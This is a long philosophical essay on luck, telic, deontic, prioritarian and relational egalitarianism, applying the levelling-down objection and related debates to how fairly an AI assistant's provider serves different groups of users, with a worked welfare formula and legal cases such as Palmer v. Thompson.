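Many egalitarians object to inequality only when people are worse off "through no fault or choice of theirs", a position known as luck egalitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, the result of a deliberate and avoidable gamble, and brute luck, which is pure chance. If one landowner grows apples to sell and another builds a swimming pool, the apple grower may fairly end up richer. If both grow apples and moths ruin one orchard, the difference is brute luck, and the unlucky grower has a claim to compensation.

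Two users might get equally vague answers from a writing assistant for different reasons. One is a native English speaker who rushed a muddled request and could have fixed it in half a minute. The other took great care, but learned English as an adult and has a small vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues found that weak organisation and thin vocabulary in a request tend to reappear in the answer. The careless user's result looks like option luck, but the careful user has a much stronger complaint because nobody chooses their first language.

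A designer could build this judgement into a measure of fairness. Measures of individual fairness require similar treatment for similar people, and *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) gives first language as an example of a feature policymakers may have to consider when deciding how similar two people are. A luck egalitarian could count users who differ only in first language as alike, and expect the assistant to serve them equally well.

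But fault and choice are only rough guides to what is fair, as Temkin now accepts. Someone who is injured while saving a drowning child chose to help, yet it may still be unfair that the rescuer ends up worse off than others. The same may be true of a user who moved abroad to look after a sick parent and now has to write in a second language. If a falling branch injures a criminal who has escaped capture, the injury is not the criminal's fault or choice, but Temkin does not think it unfair that the criminal is worse off than a law-abiding person.

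Carelessness also justifies less inequality than it may seem to. If a native speaker and a second-language speaker are equally careless but the native speaker gets a better answer, carelessness cannot justify the gap. Nor can it justify harm out of proportion to the mistake. Someone who asks a muddled question about a generator might fairly get a muddled answer, but they do not deserve carbon monoxide poisoning for failing to reread their message.

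A provider usually cannot tell why a request is unclear. Temkin admits that it is extremely hard to decide when people are worse off through no fault or choice of their own, and notes that egalitarians tend to think this is nearly always the case while their opponents tend to think it almost never is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of luck egalitarianism add that trying to find out can subject poor people to humiliating and intrusive scrutiny. An assistant that investigated its users' schooling and habits before deciding how much help they deserved would have the same problem, and it would be simpler to ask both users what they meant.

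### Long-dead Incas and distant aliens

If inequality is bad in itself, whoever the people are, then it is bad that people today are better off than Inca peasants who died centuries ago, or than aliens on a planet they will never contact. Many philosophers find this hard to believe and treat it as a reason to reject telic egalitarianism, an argument known as the scope objection. The same argument can be made about AI users. Someone who used a chatbot in 2024 and died that year got worse answers than most users get now, but few people would regard later improvements as even slightly regrettable for that reason.

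In *Incas and Aliens*, Shlomi Segall defends telic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself, against two complaints. One is that there is no good reason to hold the view, and the levelling-down objection is a complaint of this kind. The other is that the view has counterintuitive implications, such as regret about the Incas. Segall argues that both complaints are much less persuasive once we separate them.

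The separation does seem to help. Temkin objects to inequality because it is unfair for equally deserving people to fare differently, and that reason applies to an Inca peasant as much as to a neighbour. Anyone who accepts it should expect inequality between us and the Incas to be bad too. This may seem strange only because nobody can help the Incas, and a state of affairs can be bad even if nobody can change it. Still, people who are unsure whether inequality is bad in itself can reasonably take their lack of regret as some evidence that it isn't. Preda examines Segall's defence in *Aliens, Incas and the Shifting Grounds of Equality* and proposes other replies to both complaints.

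O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that the scope of equality depends on how inequality is bad, so nobody can settle it in the abstract. This seems right for AI systems. If a gap is bad because luck is unfair, it matters between any two people. If it is bad because it breeds contempt or gives some people power over others, it matters mainly between people whose lives affect each other. If it is bad because a provider has treated its users unfairly, it matters among that provider's users, even if they never meet.

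### What a provider owes its users

A deontic egalitarian can object to gaps between users without any view about Incas. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whoever is responsible for distributing a benefit should give equal shares to people with equal claims.
2. An AI provider is responsible for how well its system serves different users.
3. Users have equal claims unless there is some relevant difference between them.
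4. So the provider owes its users equal shares unless it can justify a difference.

The conclusion is only a presumption, and it leaves open what should be equal. Service quality is the most natural candidate, since a provider controls its answers far more than what people achieve with them. In *On the Scope of Egalitarian Justice*, Heath (2006) asks a similar question about society as a whole, which is whether justice requires only equal gains from co-operation or also compensation for natural inequalities. Heath thinks most egalitarians assume that it requires both. If a provider owes users only equal service, it must serve a dyslexic user as well as anyone else. If it must also compensate for natural inequalities, it has to give that user extra help until the results are equal too, which is a lot to ask of a company that did not cause the dyslexia.

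One reason to accept equal claims is joint production. Parfit describes a view on which people who produce goods together should get equal shares if none of them has a special claim. Users contribute to AI systems, for example through their ratings and conversations, but so do engineers, investors and the millions of people who wrote the training text, many of whom never use the product. As Parfit points out, the view also has the unattractive consequence that people who cannot contribute have no claims. Speakers of a language with little written text would be owed the least, although they are often served worst. Filters also remove some people's writing from training data, such as text in African American Language. It would be perverse for a developer to discard people's writing and then give them less because they had contributed little.

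Payment is a better basis for claims between a company and its customers. It can justify some differences, such as faster output for customers who pay double, but not a gap between two subscribers who pay the same price when one gets worse answers because of a dialect or a disability. The provider might reply that both bought access to the same model, just as two people can buy the same book and one can get more out of it. That reply is fair if the difference lies in how the customers use the answers, but much weaker if the model gives one of them worse answers to the same question. Payment also gives no claim to people who cannot afford to pay, and a luck egalitarian would ask whether their poverty was their own doing.

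Special claims can be reasons against equal shares or for extra help. Robert Nozick objected that most goods are not available to distribute because they already belong to someone. A company could likewise argue that it owns its model and may offer it on whatever terms it likes. Parfit sets such claims aside to study cases without them, so he does not answer the company's argument. Ownership probably entitles a company to withdraw a product or charge for it, but not to treat its customers arbitrarily once it has invited them all to rely on it.

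Some people think citizens have a claim to AI whether or not they are anyone's customers. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) discusses "universal basic agency", the idea that access to AI agents is what Rawls called a primary good, something useful for almost any plan of life, and that justice entitles all citizens to it. Everyone would have agents good enough to be useful, but some people could have better ones or more of them. It is therefore a claim to a decent minimum, mainly on the state. The law does not yet do much to support a claim on developers, at least in Europe. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the EU's AI Act "effectively silent" at the model level on sharing the benefits of agents equitably.

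A further difficulty is that most providers do not set out to serve anyone badly. Parfit notes that one reason for equal shares is to avoid favouritism. If that were the only reason, a distributor who honestly tried to divide things equally and failed by accident would have no duty to correct the result. A developer that tested its model in good faith and discovered that it served second-language speakers badly could then leave the model unchanged. This seems wrong, because once the developer knows about the gap and could close it at a reasonable cost, leaving it open is a choice that needs its own justification.

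As Parfit observes, deontic egalitarians can also limit the duty by holding that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down to theirs. Telic egalitarians cannot build this limit into their view so easily.

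## The levelling-down objection and the replies to it

If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must improve things in at least one way, however the removal comes about. Many philosophers cannot believe this of a change that harms some people and helps nobody. Parfit named their complaint the levelling-down objection, and it is probably the most influential argument against telic egalitarianism. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, gives two examples. In one, a natural disaster destroys the extra resources of the better-off, so that everyone ends up equally poor. In the other, some people can see and some are blind, and someone blinds the sighted. The argument runs as follows:

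1. According to telic egalitarianism, it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others.
2. If something is bad in itself, its disappearance is in one way a change for the better, whatever the cause.
3. A natural disaster, or the blinding of everyone who can see, could remove an inequality without benefiting anybody.
4. So if telic egalitarianism is true, the disaster and the blinding would each be in one way a change for the better.
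5. But neither would be in any way a change for the better.
6. So telic egalitarianism is false.

The blinding example is more shocking, but part of the shock may come from the assault. Temkin points out in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that an egalitarian could say nobody has any reason to maim the innocent, even if the result would be in one way better. Nobody causes the natural disaster, so in that example we judge only the outcome.

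The loss to the better-off cannot be the whole problem, because they also lose under many policies that egalitarians defend. Parfit imagines that all babies are born as twins, that one of each pair is blind, and that surgeons move one eye from each sighted twin to the blind one. He is inclined to think this would be justified. Blinding the sighted is different because the blind gain nothing from it.

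A software fault could have the same effect on the users of an AI assistant. Under P1, the most unequal of the five hypothetical policies, each member of the worse-served group gets 40 units of welfare and each member of the better-served group gets 100. If a fault ruined the better-served group's answers and left everyone at 40, a telic egalitarian would have to say that the fault did some good.

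Real cases may only look like levelling down. If two groups compete for the same jobs, giving one group worse help with applications improves the other's chances. Service quality has levelled down, but results have not, because the other group gained. We should also check whether anyone gains when a platform equalises error rates by making a classifier less accurate for one group, or equalises exposure to job advertisements by showing fewer of them.

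### Why pluralism is only half an answer

Egalitarians often reply that equality is one value among several. Temkin thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is blind, but he does not think it would be better to blind everyone. Parfit cites a similar view from Christopher Ake, who held that justice would favour imposing burdens on someone who had sudden good fortune, but that other values would override justice here.

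This reply answers the accusation that egalitarians want to blind people. The levelling-down objection, however, is that levelling down is not better in any way, and a pluralist still has to say that it is better in one way.

Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, argues that this matters even if the pluralist's overall verdict is right, because a moral theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse. A theory that condemned every murder but counted a victim's left-handedness slightly in the murder's favour would be a bad theory, even though it never recommended murder.

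### Whether a change can be better without being better for anyone

The fifth step of the argument needs support. According to *Prioritarianism* (Weber 2014), the most common support is the person-affecting claim that an outcome cannot be worse in any respect if it is worse for nobody, and cannot be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. Temkin calls this claim the Slogan and thinks it gives the objection much of its force. If the claim is true, the fifth step follows, because the disaster and the blinding are better for nobody.

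The claim also appeals to people outside debates about equality. Many economists think it irrational to pass up a change that would help some people and harm none. Temkin thinks the claim also underlies Robert Nozick's example of basketball fans who each choose to pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Nozick asks how anyone else could complain, since other people's shares have not changed. Temkin suspects that many readers would be less sure if Chamberlain's new wealth had pushed up the price of other people's food and housing.

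One of Temkin's two counterexamples is Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a generation can either live for today, using up natural resources and having children immediately, or conserve resources and have children a few years later. If it lives for today, the parents do better, but their children fare less well than the later children would have done. Most people think living for today is the worse policy, yet it is not worse for anyone. The parents gain from it. The children they have would otherwise never have existed, since children conceived later would come from different sperm and eggs and so be different people. Those later children never exist to suffer a loss.

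This refutes the unrestricted claim but not the levelling-down objection. A critic of equality can limit the claim to choices that do not affect who exists. The same people exist whether or not the disaster, the blinding or the software fault occurs, so the limited claim still covers all three cases.

The other counterexample is harder to avoid. Proportional justice is the idea that people should fare well in proportion to how well they have behaved. Temkin compares two afterlives. In the first, saints and sinners both get what they deserve. In the second, the saints fare as well as they do in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second afterlife, but most people think there is something bad about mass murderers doing better than saints.

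The philosopher John Broome replied that the second afterlife is worse for somebody, because the saints suffer an injustice and injustice is bad for its victims. Temkin doubts that the injustice harms saints who know nothing about the sinners, or who are happy for them. He also considers a version with no saints, in which sinners live as well as saints would deserve to. If that is unjust, the injustice could be bad only for the sinners, and they are enjoying their afterlife.

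Broome answered that the version without saints contains no injustice, because desert concerns only how people fare relative to one another. Temkin's response, which seems right, is that if desert were purely relative, it would make no difference to justice whether everyone flourished or everyone was wretched, as long as decent people stayed proportionately ahead of thugs. Most people also think it unjust to punish an innocent person, whatever happens to anyone else.

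Parfit rejects retribution, but he thinks the comparison with desert still counts against the person-affecting claim. He would deny that it would have been better if Hitler had suffered for his crimes without anyone else knowing, because he doubts that people have the kind of free will that deserved suffering requires. He would not deny it merely because the suffering would have done Hitler no good. If that reason is too weak to dismiss retribution, it may also be too weak to dismiss equality.

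So the person-affecting claim is probably false, at least as a general rule, but the objection can survive without it. In his 2012 article, Parfit accepts that a change might be better in some way without benefiting anyone, for example because a wrongdoer gets the punishment they deserve. He says the objection assumes only that it would not be better in any way if misfortunes made everyone equally badly off. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) also argues that the objection rests on something other than the principle Temkin attacks.

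Temkin does not understand how anyone can give up the Slogan and still find the objection crushing. In his view the critic is then only denying what the egalitarian asserts, and "an insistent denial hardly constitutes an argument". That seems a little unfair, since his own case against the Slogan depends on a reaction to saints and sinners. Someone can consistently think that something is bad when murderers prosper and that nothing is good when the sighted go blind. But without the Slogan's person-affecting claim, the objection changes from an argument based on a general principle to a judgement about particular cases, and someone who judges those cases differently has made no mistake in reasoning. Parfit thinks the objection has considerable force but is not decisive.

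Some egalitarians accept that a change must benefit someone and answer that levelling down does. They think that being worse off than others is in itself bad for a person, so the worse-off gain whenever the gap closes. Parfit replies that, in the Divided World, a misfortune in one half would then make people in the other half better off, even though they do not know the first half exists. Temkin notes that if welfare consists in getting what one wants, levelling down also benefits people who deeply want equality. The person-affecting claim is then easy to satisfy, so it no longer rules out equality as a value.

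### Equality that counts only when somebody gains

A more direct reply is to change what egalitarians value. Conditional egalitarianism holds that equality has value in itself, but only if it benefits at least one person. The fault that takes P1's users from 40 and 100 to 40 and 40 benefits nobody, so on this view the result is not better in any respect. Temkin mentions this option, though he prefers to reject the objection outright. Conditional egalitarianism fits the broader idea in ethics that a feature can matter in one setting and not in another.

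Holtug (2007), in *A Note on Conditional Egalitarianism*, argues that the view is not a plausible way to escape the objection. One difficulty is that a tiny gain is enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose the fault also slightly improves the worse-served group's answers, so that everyone ends up at 40.01. Because somebody has now gained, the whole 60-unit reduction in the gap counts as an improvement. Anyone who saw nothing good in the original fault is unlikely to change their mind because one group gained 0.01 units.

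Two steps that each satisfy the condition can also lead to a levelled-down outcome. Weber describes such a sequence while discussing the priority view, and it seems to cause even more trouble here. Starting again from 40 and 100, the first step raises the worse-served group to 41 and lowers the better-served group to 39, so the gap shrinks from 60 to 2 and one group gains. The second step brings both groups to 40, which closes the gap and benefits the group at 39. A conditional egalitarian has to say that each step makes the outcome better in respect of equality, but that the two together do not. The view can avoid this only by valuing particular changes instead of outcomes, or by giving up the principle that if B is better than A in some respect, and C is better than B in that respect, then C is better than A in it.

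On Christiano and Braynen's common-good reading, the principle of equality itself ranks states in which everyone is better off above states in which everyone is worse off. In Tom Christiano's version, as Weber reports it, equality in any good presupposes that more of the good is better than less. People care about equal welfare, but not about equal numbers of freckles, because welfare is worth having. A principle with that rationale should not count the destruction of welfare as an improvement.

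On this reading, the principle of equality itself favours P4, where the groups get 60 and 62, over P5, where both get 55, because everyone is better off under P4. That verdict is attractive, but the rationale may show only that people who value equal welfare also value welfare, which pluralists already say. If the reading also applies to the software fault, where only one group loses, it implies that 40 and 100 is no worse than 40 and 40 as far as equality is concerned. This is odd, because it is hard to see what "equality" would then mean.

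Subramanian (2011), in *Are egalitarians really vulnerable to the Levelling-Down Objection and the Divided World*, proposes a more modest version, which he compares to Christiano and Braynen's. His pluralist egalitarian accepts only two rules. A more equal distribution is better than a less equal one with the same total, and a perfectly equal distribution is better than another perfectly equal one with a smaller total. Levelling down lowers the total and starts from inequality, so neither rule applies, and the egalitarian need not call the result better in any way.

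These rules would not help a designer much, because they do not directly rank any two of the five policies. The policies all have different totals, and only P5 is perfectly equal. Subramanian goes further when he discusses the Divided World, comparing both of its states with 150 for everyone. Moving from there to 145 each sacrifices a little welfare, while moving to 100 and 200 sacrifices a lot of equality, so he thinks an egalitarian can reasonably prefer 145 each. But the same method can be applied to levelling down. Moving from 70 for everyone to 40 and 100 sacrifices equality, while moving to 40 each sacrifices only welfare. This gives the levelled-down outcome something in its favour, which the two rules were meant to prevent.

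### Whether the priority view is safer

Many people who find the objection convincing move to the priority view. The software fault gives nobody a benefit, so a prioritarian can say that nothing about it is good. But two philosophers have argued that prioritarians can answer the objection no better than egalitarians can.

Weber reports Ingmar Persson's argument that, on the priority view, levelling down raises the average moral value of the benefits that remain. It does so because it removes the benefits that make some people better off than others, which have the least moral value per unit on that view. Weber replies that prioritarians care about the total moral value of benefits, not the average. Levelling down might also raise a population's average height, and that would not be a problem for prioritarians either.

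In Weber's summary, Campbell Brown holds that one outcome is better than another in some respect if it would be better overall were that the only relevant difference between them. If everyone has 70 in one outcome, and half have 40 and half have 100 in another, the totals are the same, but a prioritarian prefers the equal outcome. Equality therefore seems to meet Brown's condition, and if it does, levelling down is better in respect of equality even for a prioritarian.

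Weber replies that equality has no value of its own on the priority view, so the levelled-down outcome is not better on that view. One can also question whether the test applies. As in the Divided World, a prioritarian can explain the whole preference by who gains and who loses, so equality is not the only thing that has changed.

Temkin draws a different lesson than Persson does. Suppose a developer can give 6 units either to users at 40 or to the same number of users at 90. Prioritarians think that helping the users at 40 improves the outcome more, although those users gain no more than the others would. They therefore reject the idea, close in spirit to the person-affecting claim, that an outcome improves only as much as people benefit. This doesn't expose them to the levelling-down objection, since they never call a change better when it is better for nobody. But having rejected that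 idea, they cannot easily attack telic egalitarianism on the ground that only benefits to people matter.

Prioritarians also have to state their view carefully. Weber shows that if they weight a person's whole gain or loss according to the person's starting level of welfare, a series of steps can make a levelled-down outcome rank as better. The usual version avoids this by weighting each unit of welfare separately.

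### How much weight equality can bear

Pluralists need to say how much equality matters compared with welfare, and the objection limits the answers they can give. Take two groups of equal size whose members get x and y, where x is no greater than y. A simple pluralist view gives the outcome the value

W = (x + y)/2 − λ(y − x)

The first part is average welfare, and the second is a penalty for the gap, with λ as the weight on equality. With λ = 0.1, narrowing the gap by 10 units counts as much as raising average welfare by one unit.

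If y rises by one unit and x stays the same, average welfare rises by half a unit and the penalty rises by λ, so W falls exactly when λ is greater than 1/2. Anyone who gives equality more weight than that must think the software fault improved matters overall, because it raised W from 70 − 60λ to 40. When λ is exactly 1/2, the terms in y cancel and W equals x, so only the worse-off group counts, as in maximin.

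This boundary matches Parfit's distinction between Strong egalitarians, who think inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it is worse for nobody, and Moderate egalitarians, who deny this. Some critics dismissed the Moderate view as trivial because, they argued, welfare would always outweigh equality. Parfit answered with three outcomes: (1) everyone at 100, (2) half at 100 and half at 200, and (3) half at 70 and half at 200. A Moderate prefers (2) to (1) but may still think (3) is worse than (1), even though the better-off gain more than three times what the worse-off lose in moving from (1) to (3). Under W, any λ between about 0.27 and 0.5 gives both rankings.

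The same formula ranks the five policies:

| Policy | Average welfare | Gap | W | Values of λ for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 70 | 60 | 70 − 60λ | below 0.125 |
| P2 | 68 | 44 | 68 − 44λ | only tied, at 0.125 |
| P3 | 66 | 28 | 66 − 28λ | 0.125 to about 0.19 |
| P4 | 61 | 2 | 61 − 2λ | about 0.19 to 3 |
| P5 | 55 | 0 | 55 | above 3 |

P2 is never the single best policy, because moving from P1 to P2 and moving from P2 to P3 each lower average welfare by two units and narrow the gap by 16. A pluralist who finds the first move worthwhile should therefore make the second too. Moderates can defend P1, P3 or P4, depending on how much they care about equality, but none of them can defend P5.

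P5 needs such a high weight because it lowers average welfare by 6 units to close a gap of 2. Arrhenius and Stefánsson call it implausible to weight inequality so heavily that an outcome like P5 need not count as worse than one like P4. A strict egalitarian, who cares only about the gap, ranks P5 first and P1 last.

The limit of 1/2 depends on the groups being equal in size. If the better-served group is a fraction p of all users, raising its welfare by one unit raises the average by only p, so the limit on λ is p. If a premium service reaches a tenth of users, a pluralist with λ = 0.2, who would choose P4 from the table, would prefer to withdraw it even if that helped nobody. Parfit reports a similar worry from Shelly Kagan, about cases where very few people become much better off than everyone else. Parfit answers that such cases are not very unequal by some measures of inequality, and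 he finds those measures more plausible.

Temkin favours adding up the undeserved gaps between every pair of people, a measure that makes the difficulty worse. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, imagines a population of n people in which one person has 2 units of welfare and everyone else has 1, so that n − 1 pairs have a gap of one unit. Levelling down takes one unit from the better-off person and removes all of these gaps. This is better overall unless each unit of gap counts for less than 1/(n − 1) units of welfare. Since n can be arbitrarily large, Gustafsson concludes that on this measure the weight of equality must be zero or negligible. Measures that average the gaps avoid this problem, as does the Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality that also adjusts for the number of people.

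Gustafsson's conclusion is less damaging for a designer than it sounds. For an assistant with a million users, each unit of the gap between two users could count for at most about a millionth of a unit of welfare. But two groups of half a million form 250 billion cross-group pairs, so these weights add up to a λ of about 0.25, which is enough to choose P4 over P3. Equality becomes negligible only if the weight has to be the same for populations of every size. A designer comparing policies for a fixed set of users can set the weight according to how many there are, which is much the same as averaging.

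### Which egalitarians should worry

The objection defeats strict egalitarianism, which ranks P5 above P4 and implies that the software fault was entirely good. It also seriously weakens the position of pluralists who give equality more weight than the limit. They too must say that the fault was good overall, even though they may look moderate in the table, where anyone with a λ between 0.5 and 3 picks P4.

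Moderate pluralists are in a much stronger position. Their only problem is the claim that levelling down is better in one respect, and that claim does not affect which policy they choose. W can also be written as (1/2 + λ)x + (1/2 − λ)y, which ranks outcomes exactly as before but contains no penalty for the gap. This version gives benefits to the worse-off group more weight than benefits to the better-off group, and every benefit counts for something as long as λ is below 1/2. Under this version, the fault is bad in every respect because it removes benefits and adds none.

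Jensen (2003) defines egalitarianism roughly as the view that a benefit has more value the worse off its recipient is relative to others, and argues that the levelling-down objection does not follow from this definition. Unlike a prioritarian, an egalitarian who adopts this definition has to explain why relative position should matter. If the explanation is that being worse off than others is unfair, and that unfairness is bad in itself, the levelling-down objection returns. However, the explanation does not affect which policy a designer should choose.

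Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection because they need not think that inequality makes outcomes worse, and relational egalitarians can avoid it if they object to domination and inferior status rather than to gaps in welfare. But a deontic view can still be open to the objection. If a provider had a duty to give everyone an equal share or nothing, it would have to withdraw good answers from English speakers until it could serve Amharic speakers equally well. A more limited duty, to raise the worse-off without bringing anyone down, would not require this.

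## Equality as a matter of how people stand to one another

Relational egalitarians want people to deal with one another as equals. They object when servants must bow to their masters or when officials can ruin people on a whim, and they care about who has how much mainly because large differences can make equal relationships harder. If they are right, the dispute over levelling down leaves out something important, because it concerns how much welfare people have and not how they treat each other. Wolff, in *Equality and Hierarchy*, finds the idea in older socialist writers such as R. H. Tawney, but much of the current debate starts from Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999).

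### Anderson against compensating for luck

Anderson criticises luck egalitarianism, which compensates people for bad luck but not for their own choices. She complains that its defenders wrote about lazy surfers and people with expensive hobbies while neglecting race, gender, class and caste. Gay and lesbian campaigners wanted to appear in public without shame or fear of violence, which is not a good that a state can divide into equal shares.

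She mainly objects that luck egalitarianism does not treat citizens with equal respect. In one example, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. On the strict version that Eric Rakowski defends, the ambulance crew could justly leave the driver to die. If the driver survived but went blind, the post office could turn away the driver's guide dog but would have to admit the dog of someone born blind. Parents who give up paid work to look after their children would have no claim to help either, since they chose to do so.

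Most luck egalitarians want to avoid these results and support compulsory insurance, arguing that people need protection from their own imprudence. Anderson replies that this amounts to telling citizens they are too stupid to run their lives.

She thinks luck egalitarianism also insults the people it does help, because it bases their claim to help on their talents or lives being inferior. If an AI provider upgraded a user's account for free and explained that it had done so because the user was badly educated and wrote poorly, the user would get better answers, but many people would rather pay than receive that message.

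A pluralist can reach the right result for the driver by adding a separate duty to save lives. But a pluralist who is also a strict luck egalitarian must still say that the driver has no claim based on equality. Anderson thinks the driver has a claim as an equal citizen, and that making a bad turn does not cancel it.

### What democratic equality guarantees

Anderson's alternative, democratic equality, guarantees all law-abiding citizens effective access, throughout their lives, to the social conditions of their freedom. Zhang (2022) explains in *Affirmative Algorithms* that these conditions correspond to three roles. People need food and shelter as human beings, a basic education as participants in the economy and society, and equal voting rights as citizens.

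Anderson's guarantee covers only the abilities that people need to relate as equals. In the United States these include a working command of English, but not a doctorate in English literature or skill at cards. The guarantee covers access to these abilities rather than achievement, so the state must make schooling available but need not ensure that everyone learns the same amount. Anderson expects people to take responsibility for any other goods they want.

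Democratic equality therefore seems to require a lot of some AI systems and little of others. If a government moved benefit claims to a chatbot, the chatbot would have to work well enough for every claimant to make a claim, including people who have difficulty reading. But the same chatbot could write better poems for some users than for others without affecting anyone's standing as a citizen.

### Why O'Neill's view is neither telic nor deontic

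Anderson says more about what citizens owe each other than about why gaps in income or welfare are bad. O'Neill takes up that question and defends what he calls Non-Intrinsic egalitarianism. On this view, distributive inequality is bad because of what it does to relations between people:

- It creates stigma, so that others treat the badly off as inferiors.
- It gives some people power to dominate others.
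- It weakens self-respect, especially among the worst-off.
- It encourages servility and deference.
- It undermines fraternal relations in society as a whole.

These effects reinforce each other. People whom others treat as inferior may come to see themselves that way and then defer to those above them, who gain even more power. O'Neill accepts that reducing inequality can also relieve suffering, but he sets this reason aside because a humanitarian who didn't care about equality could give it too.

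O'Neill rejects the telic egalitarian's claim that inequality is bad in itself. He finds that claim "merely arithmetic" and cannot see why a pattern of numbers should matter. He also rejects the deontic egalitarian's claim that inequality is bad only when someone has acted unjustly. Suppose an earthquake ruins one region and spares its neighbour. If the survivors have to beg their richer neighbours for work and put up with their contempt, the inequality harms them, even though no one caused the earthquake.

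O'Neill admits that the labels "telic" and "deontic" each fit his view a little. He thinks egalitarian relations are valuable in themselves, which sounds telic. If their value comes from the respect that people owe one another, his view also sounds deontic. He differs from telic egalitarians in attributing intrinsic value to the relations that equal shares help to produce, rather than to the equal shares themselves.

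O'Neill's case for more equal shares therefore depends on a causal link between shares and social relations. He calls it a "deep social fact" that reducing large inequalities almost always improves those relations and is generally necessary for improving them. This is plausible for wealth, which buys political influence and power over employees, but much less obvious for the quality of a chatbot's answers, since users rarely see what anyone else receives.

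### Three claims about equal standing

People who say that relational equality matters may mean any of three things:

- Relational equality is good in itself, so a society without masters and servants is in one way better even if nobody's life goes better as a result.
- Relational equality is good for people, because domination and contempt make their lives worse.
- Unequal shares matter only because they cause unequal standing.

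Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. O'Neill accepts that equal relations are good both in themselves and for people, but he does not think how people stand to one another is the only reason to object to unequal shares. He allows that some inequalities are simply unfair, for example when an institution owes several people the same benefit and gives it to only some of them. Arneson (1999) thinks relationships matter only through their effect on people's well-being, so he accepts that equal relations can be good for people but denies that they are good in themselves.

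The difference between "good in itself" and "good for people" is smaller than it looks. O'Neill quotes Parfit's remark that servility may be bad for people even if it frustrates none of their desires. Someone who agrees can object to a contented servant's position for the servant's own sake, without appealing to any value beyond what is good for people.

The claim about unequal shares has the most direct consequences for developers. If unequal shares matter only through their effect on how people stand to one another, a developer has no egalitarian reason to close an accuracy gap that does not affect how people treat one another. The other two claims leave open whether such a gap matters for some other reason.

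### Whether the relational view escapes levelling down

Someone who thinks that people's shares matter only because they affect how people stand to one another can deny that the hypothetical software fault improved anything, if it left relations between the two groups unchanged. O'Neill imagines a class-bound society, with half its people at 150 and half at 100, that turns into one where everyone is at 75 and the two halves take turns oppressing each other. He sees nothing good in this change, but telic egalitarians have to say that something about it is good.

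The relational view has more trouble with the levelling-down objection when levelling down improves relations. O'Neill compares a class-ridden society, with half the people at 100 and half at 150, to a classless one with everyone at 99. He thinks the classless society is better in one way and could even be better overall. Usually such a change would give some people something, like self-respect, even if they lost more in other ways. But O'Neill also considers a case in which nobody gains in any respect, and he still thinks equal relations would make the outcome better in one way. Here his view faces the same objection as the telic one. A relational egalitarian can avoid it by claiming only that equal relations are good for people.

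Equality can reduce welfare even when it is understood as a matter of how people stand to one another. Motchoulski (2024) argues in *Equality, efficiency and hierarchy in the workplace* that relational egalitarians had seemed able to avoid this problem by focusing on relationships, but that they cannot avoid it in firms. If workers had to negotiate every task with each other, they would spend much of the day finding partners and agreeing terms, so a firm with a chain of command tends to produce more from the same resources. Making firms more equal will therefore sometimes leave people with less.

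Motchoulski argues that some efficiency is worth giving up for equality. He points to Germany, where employees of large enough firms elect a works council that helps decide matters such as hours, breaks and dismissals. The studies he cites found that this system reduced productivity little, if at all, and may have raised it, so the example does not show that equality is worth a real sacrifice. He therefore imagines a case in which the system lowered income by one dollar per German and prevented 100,000 cases of workplace domination. With about 84 million Germans, that would be $840 for each case prevented, which seems worth paying.

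He also accepts that the answer depends on circumstances, and that much hierarchy may be tolerable in an emergency. So relational egalitarians have to weigh equality against welfare, just as pluralist telic egalitarians do. Their advantage is that they can identify someone who suffers from domination, while a telic egalitarian may be able to identify only a gap between people.

### Closed swimming pools and a pension

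American courts have had to decide whether withdrawing a benefit from everyone satisfies a right to equal treatment. In the early 1960s, after federal courts ruled against racial segregation in public facilities, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools instead of letting Black and white residents swim together. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld the closure by five votes to four, because the city denied pools to both races. Justice White wrote in dissent that closing the pools expressed an official view that Black people were unfit to associate with white people.

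Jackson reached perfect equality in access to pools by levelling down. On the relational view, this may have made inequality worse, since the city showed that it would rather have no pools than shared ones. This is also a problem for O'Neill's "deep social fact", at least as applied to a single good, because closing a gap can deepen the stigma that caused it.

In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), Robert Mathews, a retired postal worker, challenged a law that reduced his Social Security benefit because he had a government pension but exempted women in the same position. Congress had provided that if a court struck down the exemption, the women would lose it and the men would gain nothing, so Mathews could not win any money. The Supreme Court held that he could still sue, because discrimination can harm people by marking them as inferior. It also held that a court can remedy unequal treatment by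 withdrawing a benefit as well as by extending it. It then upheld the exemption as a temporary measure for people who had planned their retirement around the old rules.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile. In *Mathews* the Court recognised that unequal treatment can injure a person's standing even when no money is at stake, but in *Palmer* the majority gave no weight to that kind of injury. The legal scholar Deborah Brake argued in 2004 that before accepting levelling down as an adequate remedy, courts should ask whether withdrawing the benefit itself shows a lack of equal concern for the people who complained.

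Brake's test works well for AI products. Suppose a provider switches off voice control for everyone because it often misunderstands speakers with a particular accent. Doing this for a month while it collects better recordings shows that those speakers matter. If the provider instead removes the feature permanently because including them would be a nuisance, they lose nothing they could use, but other users are told that those speakers are to blame for the loss.

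### When users compete

Making some users worse off can help others when they compete for a positional good, such as schooling in the job market. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, gives votes as another example, since doubling everyone's votes would give no one more power.

Suppose two groups of 100 equally able applicants compete for 100 jobs using AI assistants. One group has a better assistant and gets 70 of the jobs, leaving 30 for the other. If the provider gave everyone the weaker assistant, each group would get 50. This change would level down the quality of service but not the results, because 20 more people in the worse-served group would get jobs. Someone who saw no value in equality could still support the change because its gains go to people who are worse off.

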